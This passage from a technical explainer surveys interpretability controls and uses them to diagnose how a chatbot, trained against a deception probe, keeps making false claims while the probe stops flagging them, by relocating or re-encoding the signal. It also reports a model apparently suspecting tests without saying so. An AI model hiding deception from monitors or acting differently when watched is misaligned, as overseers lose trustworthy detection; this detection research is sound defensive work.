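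*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to measure how much a probe relies on such a cue. Its probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A deception study could shuffle labels separately within the evading and ordinary texts. A probe that detects only the type of text would then do as well with shuffled labels as with real ones.

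### Control tasks

A flexible probe can succeed by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. If "cat" drew "verb", it was a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label, so the task tests the probe's capacity to memorise. The probe's selectivity is

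selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy at 97.2% on the real task and lowered it to 80.6% on the control task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to limit a probe, didn't improve selectivity.

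Control tasks also matter when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify. By the same reasoning, a fresh probe's higher recall at a new layer doesn't prove that the concept moved there.

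For a deception probe, the counterpart of a word could be a scenario, such as a particular customer's refund request. Researchers could give each scenario a random label, train the probe on some of the replies to that scenario and test it on the others. A probe that does well on this control can recognise scenarios, so researchers would need to check its result on real labels using new scenarios.

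When a probe has low selectivity, we can't tell whether it used relevant structure or spurious features, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so a low score doesn't prove that the concept is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity is a reliable measure. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that a probe's success on random labels doesn't depend on the activations. But activations carry the identity of words, which a probe needs to memorise their labels.

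### Description length

Accuracy after training doesn't show how hard a probe had to work to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure this effort with an imaginary transmission. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. With K possible labels, the total is

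code length = (size of first block) × log₂K + sum over later labels of −log₂ p(correct label)

where p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label. Usable information depends only on the lowest error a type of probe can reach, whereas this total also depends on how many examples the probe needs to get there.

Here is an invented comparison for 800 yes-or-no labels, in bits per label:

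| Block | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Last 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 280 | 435 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the nonlinear one needs more examples. Without any learning, encoding the labels would take 800 bits.

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random ones, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones 515. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy didn't.

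To test for a suspected nonlinear encoding, researchers can compare a nonlinear probe's code length on the real labels with its code length on random scenario labels. A clearly shorter code length on the real labels is better evidence of a regularity than high accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses that regularity.

### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find in it. The researchers used iterative nullspace projection to delete each property from BERT's last activations before it predicts a word. They compared the damage to BERT's predictions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

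| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with how much deleting the property hurt performance. So if a newly trained probe can detect deception in a changed model, that doesn't establish that the deceptive replies depend on the information the probe uses.

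The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing information about them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. The result also depended on the task. In the table, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly below the random control's 57.5%.

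Elazar and colleagues used another control to check whether the deletion had removed more than the intended property. They gave the property back as extra numbers and retrained the final step. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the deletion, but the same steps without any deletion also added 3 to 4 points. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other useful information too.

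To apply the method to evasion, one would delete the signal that a fresh probe has recovered and count the remaining false claims. If deletion stops far more of them than the random control does, and restoring the signal brings them back, the false claims probably depend on that signal. If they continue after deletion, the model could be relying on a nonlinear trace that the method can't delete, a copy of the signal elsewhere, or self-repair.

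### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can also change a model's behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Patching, for instance, copies part of an activation from one run into another. For a direction v of length 1, patching from text A into text B gives

new h = h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns an input x into the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero in normal use, so the output normally comes from h₃ alone. Patching from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the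 patch left h₃ unchanged.

The patch works because h₁ differs between the runs and h₂, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant direction, can change the output. The chosen direction mixes the two, so patching along it turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. A fresh probe's direction could have the same flaw, because training selects it for its correlation with the concept, and even a small dormant component can make an edit along it effective.

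Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2. It seemed to carry the order of two names in a sentence, but it lay in a feed-forward block that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that patching the residual stream, which most probes read, carries less risk of this.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this is a fact about how the network's representations are arranged, not an illusion. They also show that the proposed test for illusions can reject a good direction. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore and checks whether the rest still has the effect. In the tiny network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). The test reduces it to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, while patching along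 what remains of the misleading direction raises it to 2.6. Rescaling both remainders to length 1 brings both outputs to 5, so the test fails to pick out the correct direction with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the feed-forward blocks made the model give the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves the task itself 91.6% of the time. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' logits, and that gap can change a lot without changing the model's top answer.

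The reply weakens the test and the GPT-2 evidence, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the tiny network. A successful patch shows that a signal can change the behaviour, but researchers still have to check that it does so in normal runs. One way is to compare the values that affect the output with those from a normal run. On the input 5, a normal run gives h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 5. Patching along the correct direction reproduces those values, while the misleading patch gives 2 and 1.

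### Can a nonlinear map fit anything?

The problem is worse when researchers allow nonlinear edits. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose a simple algorithm for a task and look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs, translate the result back into an activation and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does.

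*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always give different activations and that, for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the variable itself and, when reversed, returns an activation that makes the later layers give the right answer. Researchers can therefore credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

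This also happened in their experiments, where the task was to read about one person giving something to another and name the recipient. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to Pythia language models almost perfectly, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked the model's success at the task.

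Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. The learned maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. But they generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed the problem.

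Using only linear maps reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. With one of the more flexible linear maps, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that finding such a false pathway doesn't rule out the real variable, which the model could represent nonlinearly.

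There is some reason to try linear explanations first. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in a nonlinear form, though most researchers had searched with linear maps, which tend to miss such cases. A claim of nonlinear re-encoding still needs more evidence than a successful nonlinear probe or edit. The same procedure should also fail on a network with random weights and work on scenarios and wording absent from its training data.

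### Reading activations without choosing a concept

All the probes so far need someone to name a concept and label examples of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One receives a single activation and describes it in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

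The descriptions can reveal things that a model doesn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned any suspicion. In ordinary coding work, the descriptions indicated suspicion in two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Nobody can check directly what the model suspected, but the measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

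This could help with evasion because the method doesn't depend on a fixed direction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may be able to read nonlinear information. But the paper reports no test on obfuscated activations, and its results suggest several ways in which such a test could fail:

- The reconstruction leaves out 20% to 40% of the variance. A concept that accounts for less than 1% of it could be missing from the description at almost no cost to the reconstruction.
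- The choice of layer matters. In a model with a hidden objective, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the objective's source, while those from two thirds of the way through did not. A concept that moves between layers could disappear from view.
- The descriptions often contain false details about the text. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several tokens.
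- The model that writes the descriptions might infer deception from other facts in the activation, even if the original model never did.

Another limit is the compute the method requires. Training it on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and it writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. The method seems most useful when fresh probes have failed and researchers don't know what to look for. For example, if the descriptions repeatedly mention that nobody has approved a refund, researchers can train a probe to detect the missing approval and then edit that signal.

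### A case taken through the table

In the refund chatbot example, now with invented numbers, a linear probe reads layer 20 of the chatbot's 40 layers. After the chatbot is trained further with a reward for low probe scores, the probe flags almost nothing. Judges who can't see the scores find false claims in 200 of 1,000 new replies, compared with 210 before, so the chatbot still makes false claims about as often.

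The researchers then measure recall at a 1% false positive rate. For the fresh probes, they run the same new replies through both models, so differences in text can't explain the results. The training data include evading replies and honest ones in the same formats.

| Probe | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Old linear probe, original text | 92% | 11% |
| Old linear probe, new text | 86% | 8% |
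| Fresh linear probe, layer 20 | 93% | 30% |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 30 | 71% | 88% |
| Nonlinear probe, layer 20 | 94% | 52% |

Recall fell by 84 points in total, and the new text accounts for only 3 to 6 of them, depending on the order of the comparison. On the original text, the probe's recall is 85% for a control model trained without the probe's signal, so ordinary training accounts for about 7 of the 81 points lost there. Neither different text nor an outdated probe can therefore be the main cause of the drop.

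A fresh linear probe at layer 20 catches only 30% of the false claims, but it would work there if the only change were a subspace shift. Recall at layer 30 has risen by 17 points. With 200 false claims in the test, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is roughly 9 to 25 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in which replies were tested.

That leaves the pair marked B, relocation and nonlinear re-encoding. The nonlinear probe at layer 20 does better than the linear one, with 52% recall, but its 2,000 training labels take 1,500 bits to transmit, compared with 700 for the linear probe at layer 30. When the researchers test both on questions about cancelled subscriptions, the nonlinear probe's recall falls by about a third, to 34%, while the layer-30 probe loses very little and still reaches 85%.

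Finally, the researchers delete the signal at layer 30 and rerun the 200 prompts that led to false claims. The changed model makes 56 false claims (28%), compared with 190 when they delete the same number of random directions instead. The original model still makes about 80% of its false claims after the same procedure. The changed model therefore depends much more on the signal at layer 30 than the original did.

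Relocation is the best explanation, because the signal fell at layer 20, rose at layer 30 and became more important there. But a nonlinear code at layer 20, decoded before layer 30, would produce the same changes at layer 30. The nonlinear probe's modest recall, and its further drop on subscription questions, are some evidence against such a code, though 2,000 labels may have been too few for the probe to learn it. The 56 remaining false claims could come from another copy of the signal or from self-repair. A second training run might also give different results. The most useful next step is to train the nonlinear probe on ten times as many labels from more varied conversations. If its recall on subscription questions then rose from 34% to 80%, and the same probe failed on a network with random weights, nonlinear re-encoding would become a serious alternative to relocation.
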